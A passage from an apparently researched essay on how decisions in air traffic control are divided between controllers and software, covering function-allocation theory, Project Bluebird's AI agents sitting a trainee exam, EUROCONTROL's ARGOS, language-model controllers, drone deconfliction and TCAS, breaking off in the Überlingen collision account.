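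Rewriting a paragraph is very different from handling a radar failure, though, and aviation has little experience of machines that improvise. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes the machine learning systems introduced so far as "just more automation", with pilots and controllers still in command. Improvisation and judgement in unfamiliar emergencies are therefore the entries on the lists most open to dispute. They are also the strengths people usually have in mind when they want to reserve decisions for humans.

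### Are people and machines comparable at all?

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the various versions of the list but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that the comparison requires describing a person in the machine's terms, and that an engineer can replace a person described that way. He concluded that comparing them always ends with designing people out of the system. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary. In a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, he wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have "no flexibility whatsoever".

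How a task is described largely determines whether it goes to a person or a program. Suppose someone describes part of a controller's job as finding every pair of aircraft that will pass within 5 miles of each other in the next ten minutes. Given good data, a program can do that better than a person. If the description is instead "notice what needs attention", it is unclear how to write the program or score the result.

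Fitts came to a similar view. In 1962 he wrote that anyone who fully understood how a person performs a function could presumably build a machine to do it at least as well, and that failure to build one "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology. On this view, the human column lists what psychologists had not yet explained, and one would expect it to shrink.

Machine learning has weakened Jordan's argument, because a program can now learn a task from examples without anyone describing the task exactly. It has also weakened his contrast between flexible people and consistent machines, because a language model is less consistent and much more flexible than the machines he knew. People and machines can also be compared by results, such as how often aircraft lose separation, without describing how either works.

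His point about complementarity has held up better. In the invented trial from earlier, the controllers had four losses of separation and the program had eight. Suppose the program makes suggestions and the controllers decide. Together they might have one loss of separation, because each catches the other's mistakes, or six, because the controllers accept some of the program's bad suggestions. Nobody could predict which from their separate scores.

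### Does automation simply take a task away?

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so counting who does which task misses its main effects. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They therefore reject another assumption behind lists of strengths, that a designer can move one task to a machine and leave the rest of the job as it was.

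The 1951 report gives the example of American control centres that had installed new boards to display the progress of flights. In most centres, assistants could no longer see what the controller was doing, so they couldn't help as much or learn the job by watching. The new equipment had disrupted training even though nobody had given that task to a machine. Fitts and colleagues thought the government might soon need special schools to train controllers.

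*Flight to the Future* (1997), the earlier of the two reports by the National Research Council's air traffic control panel, gives a newer example. Each aircraft on a radar screen has a small block of text beside it, and in heavy traffic the blocks overlap. Software can move them apart to keep them readable. But some controllers judge the relative positions of aircraft by looking at the blocks, and this habit can mislead them when the software moves the blocks.

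The same report also has a counterexample. The panel judged that automatic hand-offs, which began in the 1970s, had a "clear and unambiguously favorable" effect on controllers' workload and communications. Automatic hand-offs probably did change the job, as Dekker and Woods could reply, but the change was mild and welcome. A designer who had treated it as simply replacing a person with a machine would not have made a serious mistake. Their argument seems most useful as a reason to test a whole job after automating part of it, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the job will always change much.

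Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of this type never say whether to automate a particular function. The complaint is fair, because however well a controller and a program cooperate, somebody still has to choose whether the program waits for approval before it sends a clearance. A 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, which *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) summarises, recommends as a compromise that designers compare several ways of dividing the work and set out the gains and losses of each.

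### The case for keeping the list

Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading", but a review in 1997 found it was still the most widely used technique for function allocation. De Winter and Dodou think it deserves its popularity. They judge it as a scientific theory, by criteria such as plausibility, simplicity and how well it fits new cases. They argue that it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that engineers automate the functions machines do better and leave the rest to humans.

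More detailed models exist, but de Winter and Dodou point out that most apply to one narrow problem and many were tested only in laboratories. One model calculates how long a car should wait between messages to its driver, using the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. De Winter and Dodou doubt that its precise answers would hold on a real road, and it doesn't apply to any other machine. They also credit the 1951 report with predicting problems that made other researchers famous decades later, such as pilots losing their manual skills because they rely on the autopilot.

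A weakness of this defence is that it makes the theory hard to refute. If the theory is that engineers automate whatever machines do better, it survives however many entries move from one column to the other. De Winter and Dodou make much the same criticism of theories of complementarity.

The list's strongest defenders present it as a way to explain or predict how tasks are allocated, and they say that as a theory it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. A theory can predict which tasks engineers will automate without showing that they should automate them. Someone who cites the list to argue that controllers must keep the final decision is using it for a purpose that these defenders do not claim for it.

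### Human-centred automation

By the 1980s airlines had a practical reason to want something better than a list of human strengths. Automatic ground-proximity warnings had sharply reduced how often crews mistakenly flew airliners into terrain, but *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) described a newer kind of accident in which automation played a part. In Detroit, for example, the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet apparently did not check that the aircraft was set up correctly for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. Billings, a NASA researcher, suggested that crews may have come to rely on warnings meant only as a backup. The airlines' trade association complained that there was no scientific philosophy for dividing tasks between pilots and machines.

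Billings started from the pilot's command of the flight rather than from a comparison of human and machine abilities. Pilots are responsible for a flight's safety, so they must be in command of it. To command effectively they must be involved, and to be involved they must be informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to be predictable. The automation should also monitor the pilots. Pilots should be able to tell what the automation is set to do, and the automation should have data on what the pilots intend to do. Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, extended these principles to air traffic management.

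Being involved and well informed in Billings's sense requires more than a right of veto. A controller who can cancel a program's clearance, but had no part in working it out and doesn't know why the program rejected the alternatives, meets neither condition.

The FAA turned the principle into a rule for its own equipment. *Automation*, a chapter of its design standard, requires that automated systems never remove the user from the command role. It gives two reasons, that the user is ultimately responsible and that automation can fail. But people fail too, so the second reason supports human command only if they fail less often than the automation, or can usually recover when it fails. Another rule in the chapter allows automation only where it improves performance "without reducing human involvement", which, read literally, would forbid the automatic hand-offs that worked so well.

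Thomas Sheridan, who had helped devise the ten-level scale, objected that "human-centred" had come to mean too many things. In *Human Centered Automation: Oxymoron or Common Sense?* (1995) he collected its meanings and pointed out that they conflict. Some people meant keeping the human in the loop or giving the human final authority. Others meant making the human's job easier or reducing human error.

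Three designers could give the controller over southern Germany three incompatible tools on these grounds. One tool proposes a solution that the controller accepts with a keystroke, which makes the job easier. Another hides its proposal until the controller has worked out a solution, which keeps the controller involved but adds work. A third blocks any clearance that would put two aircraft in conflict, which reduces human error but takes away the controller's final authority. All three designers could call their work human-centred, so the term doesn't help anyone choose between the tools.

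### What the American panel recommended

The National Research Council panel adopted the phrase in 1998 but gave it a meaning closer to Fitts's ideas than to Billings's. The panel said designers should choose what to automate by looking for human weaknesses to compensate for and strengths to exploit. It added that controllers should help develop the tools and try them in simulators, and that managers should introduce the tools gradually and watch closely for problems.

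The panel recommended high levels of automation for gathering, combining and presenting information. Computers had already taken over much of the work of identifying aircraft, updating altitudes and smoothing jumpy radar tracks, and controllers generally found the results useful. The panel also wanted programs that would help controllers space arriving aircraft and resolve conflicts.

The National Research Council panel was more cautious about automating the selection of actions, which it limited to level 4 for risky and uncertain tasks. It added that when a program suggests a single solution, the controller should still issue the clearance by voice or by hand, because this encourages the controller to read the suggestion first. For similar reasons, it wanted pilots to make an active choice before an instruction sent by data link entered the aircraft's flight computer.

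The panel also considered free flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and, in its stronger versions, avoid other aircraft without asking a controller. The panel recommended extreme caution about moving further towards free flight and concluded that authority should stay on the ground for the foreseeable future. Authority on the ground is centralised. Under free flight it would shift among pilots, airline dispatchers and controllers, and people might be unsure who had it at a given moment.

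### Which of the panel's reasons have expired?

Some of the reasons were about the machines of the 1990s. In 1997 the National Research Council panel wrote that automation was far from able to do the whole job, especially detecting and responding to its own failures, partly because its models of decision making were too simple. A year later the panel judged that systems that learn were not ready for operational use. Machine learning now supports aviation workers in a number of areas, so that judgement is at least partly out of date. The other claims may still be true, but relying on them now would require testing current programs.

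The panel also argued that neither a technology nor its designer can foresee every possibility in a complex environment, so controllers' experience and judgement will be needed. It is probably true that no designer can foresee everything, but neither can controllers or the people who write their procedures. The argument therefore also depends on people coping better than machines with what nobody foresaw. The panel wrote only that humans "are thought to be" more flexible, adaptable and creative, which repeats the human column of the Fitts list.

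Other reasons concern people and would remain even if the software improved. Skills fade when people stop using them. The panel called the evidence for this nearly universal, though it admitted that nobody knew the size of the effect in air traffic control. It also expected controllers to be less aware of the traffic as automation made the airspace busier and more complicated. More reliable software could make both problems worse, since controllers would get even less practice.

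But lost skills and awareness are dangerous mainly if someone may have to take over. The panel's central premise was that controllers must be able to step in when automation fails, and even assume manual control. This becomes harder if automation achieves its purpose of fitting more aircraft into the sky. If a program can safely handle forty aircraft in a sector and an unaided controller can handle fifteen (both figures are invented), the controller cannot take over at full load. Managers would have to limit traffic to what people could handle, or find some other way to recover from a failure.

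The argument about authority doesn't depend on the technology of the time either, but it supports having one clear authority, which need not be human. A single program on the ground would meet that requirement as well as a controller would, and better than a controller and a program that can each override the other.

The panel recommended that recovery from failure should not depend on skills that are likely to fade. Designers might achieve this with a second, independent program that keeps aircraft apart while traffic thins out. Much of the panel's case for stopping at level 4 would then disappear, even if people remained better at judgement. If designers could not achieve it, there would be a case for having controllers keep practising even the tasks that a machine does better.

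## Can a machine control air traffic?

The American panel stopped at level 4 partly because of what machines could do in the 1990s, so it matters how well current programs can control traffic. Collision-avoidance systems on aircraft already choose one kind of emergency manoeuvre. A controller has the much broader job of choosing clearances for a whole sector, hour after hour. Engineers have been trying to automate that job for about fifty years.

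### Attempts since the 1970s

In 1974 the engineering company TRW completed *Automation Applications in an Advanced Air Traffic Management System* for the US Department of Transportation. TRW broke air traffic management into tasks, considered which of them machines should do, and described how a service that relied on labour could come to rely mainly on machines. The work was done on paper, for a future network that the government never built, and the FAA went on improving its existing system.

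The FAA and MITRE, a non-profit research company, then planned a system called AERA (Automated En Route Air Traffic Control). Its computer would eventually plan conflict-free paths over a large area and send the clearances itself, while people dealt with exceptions. The FAA divided the work into stages. AERA 1 would predict conflicts, AERA 2 would also suggest solutions, and AERA 3 would carry them out. MITRE developed the methods and built prototypes.

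The AERA programme depended on new computers that the FAA ordered from IBM in 1988, but the FAA cancelled much of that order in 1994 after long delays and rising costs. Only AERA 1 led to a tool that controllers used. From the late 1990s, that tool warned them of conflicts up to twenty minutes ahead and let them test a change of route before issuing it, but they still chose the solution. Nobody tried letting a machine choose on real traffic, so AERA's failure is weak evidence that a machine would have chosen badly.

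Robert Wesson and colleagues at the RAND Corporation had doubted the plan much earlier, in *Scenarios for Evolution of Air Traffic Control* (1981), a report for the FAA that compared AERA with other possible futures. They thought it unwise to pursue full automation at the expense of less automated systems, and they doubted that controllers with little to do in normal times could take over when the computer failed. They preferred "shared control", in which the controller stays in charge of the traffic and assigns particular tasks to the computer. They argued from scenarios rather than trials, and most of their argument would apply even to a program that made perfect decisions until it failed.

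NASA came closer to testing whether software can control traffic. In the late 2000s, Thomas Prevot and colleagues at its Ames Research Center simulated air traffic at normal, double and triple levels. In some runs controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft by hand, and in others software resolved them and sent new routes to the aircraft by data link. Controllers working by hand managed normal traffic but were overloaded at the higher levels, where the software still resolved most conflicts. The software had more trouble with conflicts that appeared at short notice, for example when a climbing aircraft strayed from its predicted path.

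These simulations assumed that aircraft had data links and that the ground computer had good information about where each was going. American airspace had little of either. Traffic also grew much more slowly after 2008 than planners had expected, which made the project less urgent. Nobody could convincingly say what would happen if the software failed with three times the normal traffic in the sky.

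### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. NATS announced that the project would produce an AI system to run part of the airspace in live trials, which would be a world first. NATS also describes a more modest aim of developing programs that could advise controllers.

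The researchers call these programs agents and test them in a digital twin, a simulation built from data about the real system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which reproduces the airspace of the London Area Control Centre from flight plans, weather data, controllers' clearances and the records of more than 20 million flights. A researcher can give an agent control of one of the 32 sectors while aircraft everywhere else follow the paths they really flew. Once an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the simulator calculates how the aircraft responds to each clearance.

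The twin generates climbs and speeds at random from patterns in past flights, because the task would be too easy if every simulated aircraft climbed exactly as expected. Two airliners of the same type may climb at quite different rates because one is heavier, and a controller usually doesn't know the weight of either. The twin can also delay the pilot's response and move the aircraft with a "true" wind that differs from the forecast the agent receives. It runs up to 200 times faster than real time, which helps programs that need thousands of hours of practice.

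### An exam designed for people

A program can keep simulated aircraft 5 miles apart and still control them in a way that no professional would accept. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the practical exam from Area Basic, the five-month course that every new NATS trainee takes. Trainees work through about thirty practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take an exam on exercises they have not seen. The researchers recreated both sets in the twin. Developers could run their agents on the practice set as often as they liked, but the exam set stayed hidden.

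In the exam, an agent controls traffic in three thirty-minute exercises while an instructor watches. The instructor writes a report on each exercise and grades each skill as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. An assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor usually forgives a small isolated slip but not a pattern of errors. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

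Instructors grade trainees on six skills. For the agents, the researchers kept four:

- safety
- controlling, which means giving effective instructions
- planning
- coordination, which means making and keeping agreements with neighbouring sectors about how each aircraft will arrive

The exercises left out communication and human factors. The agents never had to speak to a pilot or catch a wrong readback, because their clearances went straight to the simulated aircraft. They also did not have to negotiate with neighbouring controllers, because those agreements were fixed in advance.

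The researchers also tested the exam itself by replaying in the twin the clearances that trainees had given in the college's simulator. In each exam exercise, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of their original paths. Instructors thought this was close enough to preserve the intended conflicts.

They then tested whether instructors would agree on the grades. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), far above the values for randomly shuffled grades. They agreed as consistently about agents as about trainees. The agents' grades are therefore unlikely to reflect one instructor's personal judgment, although this test would not detect a bias that all the instructors shared.

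### How Hawk and Falcon choose clearances

Two prototype agents took the exam in January 2025. One of them, Hawk, follows a decision tree that its developers based on training materials and interviews with experts. Its main rules find and resolve conflicts, for example by turning two aircraft apart so that they can safely exchange levels. Other rules are then meant to shorten each route and reduce the time spent below cruising level. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hawk plans only as far as the next clearance, though someone watching a series of its clearances may think it is following a longer plan.

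Falcon does plan ahead. It represents each aircraft's path through the sector as a series of points, each with a flight level. An algorithm tries many random variations of these paths, scores them for safety and efficiency, and uses the best ones to decide where to search next. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon finds an efficient path for it and identifies the other aircraft this path would affect. It then adds any aircraft that those aircraft would affect in turn, and optimises the paths of the whole group together.

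In the conflict over southern Germany, Hawk might apply a rule for crossing traffic and stop the Munich departure's climb at 36,000 feet. Falcon might calculate that a slight turn now and a climb four minutes later would save fuel. A controller could recognise Hawk's solution at once, while Falcon's might look odd even if it was better.

### What the examiners found

Neither agent passed in January. Hawk's developers revised it and entered it again in August, when it came closer to passing. In the table, "pass" means the assessor found a skill satisfactory.

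| Attempt | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents, Falcon and Hawk, failed on safety, although the assessor recorded no losses of separation by Falcon and wrote that Hawk maintained separation throughout. NATS teaches trainees to ensure separation as well as maintain it, and the agents failed because they did not ensure it. Ensuring separation means giving clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if they received no further instructions.

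Suppose the controller clears the Munich departure to 36,000 feet while the airliner from Madrid is at 37,000. If the radio then fails, the departure levels off safely below the airliner. If the controller instead clears it to 37,000 feet and intends to turn it a minute later, the two aircraft may never come within 5 miles of each other, but their safety depends on the pilot receiving the instruction to turn. The assessor noted six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one clearance that was unsafe when Hawk gave it.

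The machines are failing because of their methods, even though no aircraft got too close. Ninety minutes of simulated traffic is much too short to measure how often an agent would cause a rare disaster. Checking whether the agent's method allows for a lost radio call is a reasonable substitute, and examiners judge human trainees the same way.

Hawk improved a good deal between its two attempts. In January it missed the agreed exit level three times, once by enough to involve two other sectors. Its developers then changed its rules so that it would detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position for later climbs and descents. In August every aircraft left at the right level. However, Hawk seems to have faced the same three exercises both times, and by August its developers had read the assessor's comments on the first attempt. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those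 exercises.

In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads NATS's research on AI and digital twins, gave a more favourable account of the first test. He said the researchers had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and that it then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. He thought "the real issue was processing power" and that the agent's design was sound.

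Cannon's explanation may be true of one agent, presumably Falcon, since Hawk doesn't plan beyond the next clearance. But Cannon's mention of teamwork is odd, because coordination is the one skill in which Falcon was satisfactory. The explanation also can't fully account for both failures. Hawk went from failing four skills to failing one after its developers revised its logic, which suggests that the logic had been a large part of the problem. Carvell and colleagues report no second attempt by Falcon, so Cannon's explanation remains untested.

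More recent evidence is also mixed. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud as they watched both agents run a simulated sector. Hawk treated one aircraft as a hazard because it was catching up with another at 12 knots, which the controllers thought hardly mattered because it would take five minutes to gain a mile. They also couldn't see why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own route. These two complaints are about fussiness rather than danger, but the controllers often judged the agents to be below professional standard. The findings are preliminary and include no scores.

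Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, directly checks for the fault that the examiners found in Hawk and Falcon. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe its cycle, which repeats every few seconds:

1. Mallard plans an efficient path for every aircraft and simulates up to an hour of traffic.
2. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilots, and a radio failure in which aircraft keep to their last clearance for fifteen minutes.
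3. If two aircraft get too close in any version, it tries a standard remedy, such as making one climb while the other descends.
4. It simulates the whole sector again, in case the remedy has caused a new conflict. If so, it tries to fix that as well, or goes back and tries a different remedy.
5. It issues clearances only once it has a plan that is safe in every version.

To keep the number of options manageable, Mallard assumes that aircraft follow fixed lanes, 3.5 miles either side of the centre of each route. Much real airspace is not arranged this way. Mallard's developers have discussed its behaviour with controllers and tested it in simplified scenarios, but they have not yet tested it on the exam.

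### What would a pass show?

If an agent passed in all four skills, that would be strong evidence that machines can choose safe and orderly clearances in ordinary traffic. It would also show that, under exam conditions, a program can meet a standard that instructors apply by judgement, which many people doubt.

Passing the Area Basic exam would not show that an agent was ready for real traffic, just as it doesn't for people. Area Basic is an early stage of training, and a trainee who passes must still complete more advanced courses and learn a real sector before getting a licence. The agents' version of the exam is narrower still, because pilots don't make unexpected requests, neighbouring sectors don't refuse aircraft, and the examiners can switch off the wind if an agent can't handle it.

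Examiners can also infer less when a machine passes than when a person does. When a person passes, examiners can reasonably assume many abilities that the exam never tested. A trainee who can plan a sector can also understand a frightened pilot or realise that a radar display has frozen. These abilities don't need testing in the first five months, because nearly everyone who gets that far has them or can learn them. An agent could have every skill the exam tests but lack these abilities. A test designed for people may therefore leave out some of the abilities that most need testing in a machine.

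### The shadow trial

NATS planned a more realistic test for 2026. Karp and Iannotta described it in the magazine Aerospace America as a shadow trial, in which an agent would receive live data about aircraft over Britain but send instructions only to copies of those aircraft in the digital twin. The data would flow one way, so the agent could not instruct a real aircraft. Researchers would compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty at the same time.

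The partners had already rehearsed with recorded traffic. An agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers directed the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but thought it unlikely that anyone could perfectly automate the entire task. It planned to turn to more modest uses after the trial.

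At the beginning of 2026, the live trial was still an aim. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the capability to handle live data was in development, and they did not yet claim to have shown that the twin was accurate enough for its intended uses. As of early December, the partners do not appear to have announced that the trial has taken place. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform based on the technology for a different purpose, to assess people applying to become controllers (NATS, 2026).

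Even a successful shadow trial would be partly a simulation. If the agent turns an aircraft left and the human controller turns the real one right, the aircraft and its simulated copy are then in different places, and the simulator determines what happens to the copy. The controller in the next sector sees only the real aircraft, so nobody responds to what the agent has done. The more an agent's choices differ from a controller's, the less useful the live data are for judging whether those choices would have worked. The trial would be most useful for testing whether an agent can cope with the density of real traffic and with gaps in real data, which the exam hardly covers.

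### ARGOS starts with the easy traffic

EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht, which manages the upper airspace over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany, is developing a system called ARGOS. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, describes two ways to reach full automation. One is to automate more and more functions for all traffic, but this leads to a stage where people mostly monitor a machine's decisions. To avoid that stage, Maastricht has chosen the other way, which is to fully automate simple traffic first and then extend automation to harder cases.

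According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, ARGOS is meant to propose the best solutions to a controller and, in certain conditions such as night traffic, to carry them out by itself. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it would therefore work at about level 4 when it proposes solutions to a controller and at level 7 or above when it acts by itself.

Its designers began with a few simple requirements. Aircraft must be 5 miles apart now, 6 miles apart in one minute and 8 miles apart in eight minutes. The margin presumably grows because predictions become less certain further ahead. Within those limits, ARGOS tries to send each aircraft straight to its exit point from the airspace, let it climb as soon as possible and keep it high for as long as possible. After sending a new level by data link, it can check the level the crew selected, much as a human controller does. It solves conflicts with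 hand-designed rules of thumb, but Hendrickx describes using machine learning to predict speeds and rates of climb.

Under this plan, someone has to decide which flights are simple. De Rooij (2025) studied this with Maastricht's controllers in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*. In an early experiment, the controllers could delegate any flights to the automation, and they mostly ignored the suggestions on the screen. Most rejected giving the machine one sector and keeping another. They preferred to divide flights by how much each one interacted with others.

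In a later experiment, controllers looked at snapshots of real traffic and rated how complex a particular flight was. They disagreed about the flights in the middle but reliably picked out the simplest and the most complex. That is encouraging for ARGOS, which could start with the flights that nearly everyone finds easy. In the final experiment, however, there were more conflicts between automated and human-controlled aircraft when the automation lacked some of the instructions that controllers use, or did not follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors. De Rooij concluded that full automation of a subset of flights looked feasible but that fully autonomous air traffic control would not arrive soon.

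Carvell and colleagues regard ARGOS as the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions, but it is not yet in operation. EUROCONTROL's *Contract Award Notice* (2026) records that in July 2026 the centre hired a contractor to provide a programmer for "ARGOS PROTO" for up to three years, which suggests that ARGOS is still a prototype. Neither Hendrickx nor the factsheet gives error rates, so ARGOS is better evidence of what a major control centre thinks is worth building than of what a machine can do.

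### Agents that learn, and agents that talk

Hawk and Mallard apply techniques that experts described to their developers. A program can instead use reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error in a simulator. Such programs tend to make constant tiny corrections, which nobody could read out over a radio. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a method from Bluebird that combines these corrections into single instructions. The tests used an artificial sector, with two aircraft for turns and only one for climbs and descents.

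*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes an agent that reached its target while avoiding a no-fly zone, along with maps of which inputs most affected its choices at each moment. Such maps might help a controller understand why a program recommends a left turn. But experiments on this scale leave out most of the difficulty of a real sector, where the number of pairs that could conflict grows much faster than the number of aircraft, from one pair with two aircraft to 190 with twenty.

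Language models' strengths are nearly the opposite of Hawk's. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them as the controller in a recorded conversation with the pilot of a light aircraft near San Francisco. The pilot's 36 transmissions stayed the same whatever the model replied. Another language model, GPT-5.5, graded the replies from 1 to 5. The nine models averaged about 4.1 for both correct callsigns and conciseness, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. An expert who graded a sample of the replies scored them about a point higher, but also gave the lowest marks for the correctness of the instructions.

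The models performed worse with elaborate instructions. With the longest set of rules, they often just replied "Roger", and each such reply made the next more likely. In one example, a model replied "Roger" several times in a row and failed to transfer the pilot to the next controller. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with what the real controller had said, the model handled the same moment correctly.

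A program that sounds competent while giving wrong instructions is dangerous, because a pilot may judge a controller partly by fluency. However, the experiment was a harsh test of decision making, because the models had no radar picture and did not know where other aircraft were. A human controller who could hear only the pilot would also get many instructions wrong. Ghazanfari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend connecting models to live information rather than writing longer prompts.

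Language models have done better with access to traffic data. In 2024 Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun of Delft University of Technology connected one to a simulator, where it could look up aircraft and send commands. Their best version resolved 119 of 120 conflicts, each involving up to four aircraft. Training on the task can also help. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), an off-the-shelf model that had to keep small drones apart often let them nearly collide. It became safer after training on decisions that people had labelled.

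A machine that fully replaced a controller would need both the skills that Bluebird tests and those that Ghazanfari and colleagues test. It would have to choose a good clearance, say it clearly, and revise it when the pilot answers "unable". Engineers could combine a planner such as Mallard with a language model that handles the radio, but the combination might not work even if each part did well in its own tests.

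### Drones that software already keeps apart

Software already plans how to keep some small drones apart. In July 2024 the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without observers on the ground to watch for other aircraft. Before a flight, each company's software shares which blocks of air the drone will occupy and when. If the planned flight would overlap with another company's, the software changes the route or timing. No air traffic controller approves the individual flights. The European Union has similar rules for U-space, where each drone flight needs an authorisation, which a service provider's software can issue after checking for overlaps.

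These drones are an exception to the claim that only people can arrange separation between aircraft. There are good reasons to treat them differently from airliners, since they carry parcels rather than passengers, fly below 400 feet, and can often hover or land if something goes wrong. The software also does much of its work before take-off, which makes the task more like flow management than a controller's minute-by-minute decisions. Success with drones is therefore only modest evidence that software could separate airliners.

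It is harder for drones to share the sky with aircraft that carry people. Under the U-space rules, controllers can temporarily close part of the drones' airspace, for example to let a helicopter through. Janisch, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in a simulation in which ten controllers moved the boundaries of the drones' airspace and left the routes of individual drones to an automated service.

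This resembles the division by area that most of de Rooij's controllers rejected. It may suit drones better, because helicopters need their airspace only occasionally, whereas airliners at Maastricht cross one sector after another. If drones and helicopters shared the same airspace all day, controllers would have to move the boundaries so often that they would in effect be directing the drones themselves.

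## Are there safety decisions that people should not make?

No machine yet controls a whole sector of airliners, but machines have made some narrower safety decisions for decades. In at least one case, the rules now forbid people to do the opposite of what the machine decides. Machines make these decisions mainly because people take too long to make them.

### What fits into nineteen seconds

Two airliners that meet head-on at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, so they cover the 5-mile separation standard in about 19 seconds.

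Suppose a controller notices two aircraft when they are exactly 5 miles apart and knows at once what to do. In 2002 a controller in Zurich took just under eight seconds to give an urgent instruction, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU. With the same delay, and another five seconds for the pilots to react, about six seconds remain before the aircraft meet. An aircraft that starts climbing then, and builds up to a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, gains roughly 100 feet, less than twice the height of a Boeing 787.

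Controllers rarely have so little time, because the nineteen seconds matter only when the earlier layers of protection have failed. Such failures still happen. On 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing flew towards each other at 36,000 feet on the same airway near the Canary Islands, as the German news site aero.de reported in *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026). The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, sounded an alarm in both cockpits. The Airbus descended 500 feet, the Boeing climbed 400, and both continued safely. Spanish investigators are looking into the cause.

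### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

The FAA's guide to TCAS describes a cycle that repeats about once a second:

1. The unit sends out a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
2. The unit divides the distance to each aircraft by the rate at which it is shrinking, which gives the approximate time to closest approach. It makes a similar calculation for altitude.
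3. At cruising height, if the aircraft are less than 48 seconds apart and their altitudes are also too close, a voice calls "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre yet.
4. At 35 seconds, the unit models a climb and a descent. It prefers a direction that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude, and picks the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough vertical distance, about 600 feet at most cruising levels.
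5. The units on the two aircraft exchange their choices by data link, so that if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".
6. The unit keeps checking. It can strengthen the advisory or reverse it, and announces "clear of conflict" when the danger is over.

In the head-on case, the gap between the aircraft shrinks by just over 9 miles in 35 seconds. If one crew reacts in five seconds and climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it gains about 700 feet even if the other aircraft does nothing. Time alone would be a poor trigger when one aircraft drifts slowly towards another, because the two can get very close while the calculated time stays long. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which is 1.1 miles at cruising height.

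Engineers had working collision-avoidance devices by the early 1970s. The FAA and the airlines rejected them because frequent unnecessary alarms near busy airports would have made crews stop trusting them. TCAS then went through something like the shadow trial that NATS planned for its agents. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype on about 900 hours of scheduled flights with the display hidden from the pilots. Five years later, its pilots could see and act on an improved version. Tests of the logic have continued, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analysed about 8.4 million simulated encounters, some more extreme than pilots typically meet.

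The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. They also found that it would cause some that would not otherwise have happened, for instance because another aircraft reports the wrong altitude or turns unexpectedly. A rule that no machine may put an aircraft in danger would therefore have prohibited TCAS and left many more aircraft in danger.

### Überlingen

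On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people, most of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles, and both had working TCAS units. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for that airspace.

One controller was on duty there. His colleague had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians' work on the radar system had switched off the visual conflict alert, and nobody had made this clear to the controller. The direct telephone lines were off too. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, so he was working at two screens with different scales and on two radio frequencies. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own alert two minutes before the collision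 and tried eleven times to telephone him.

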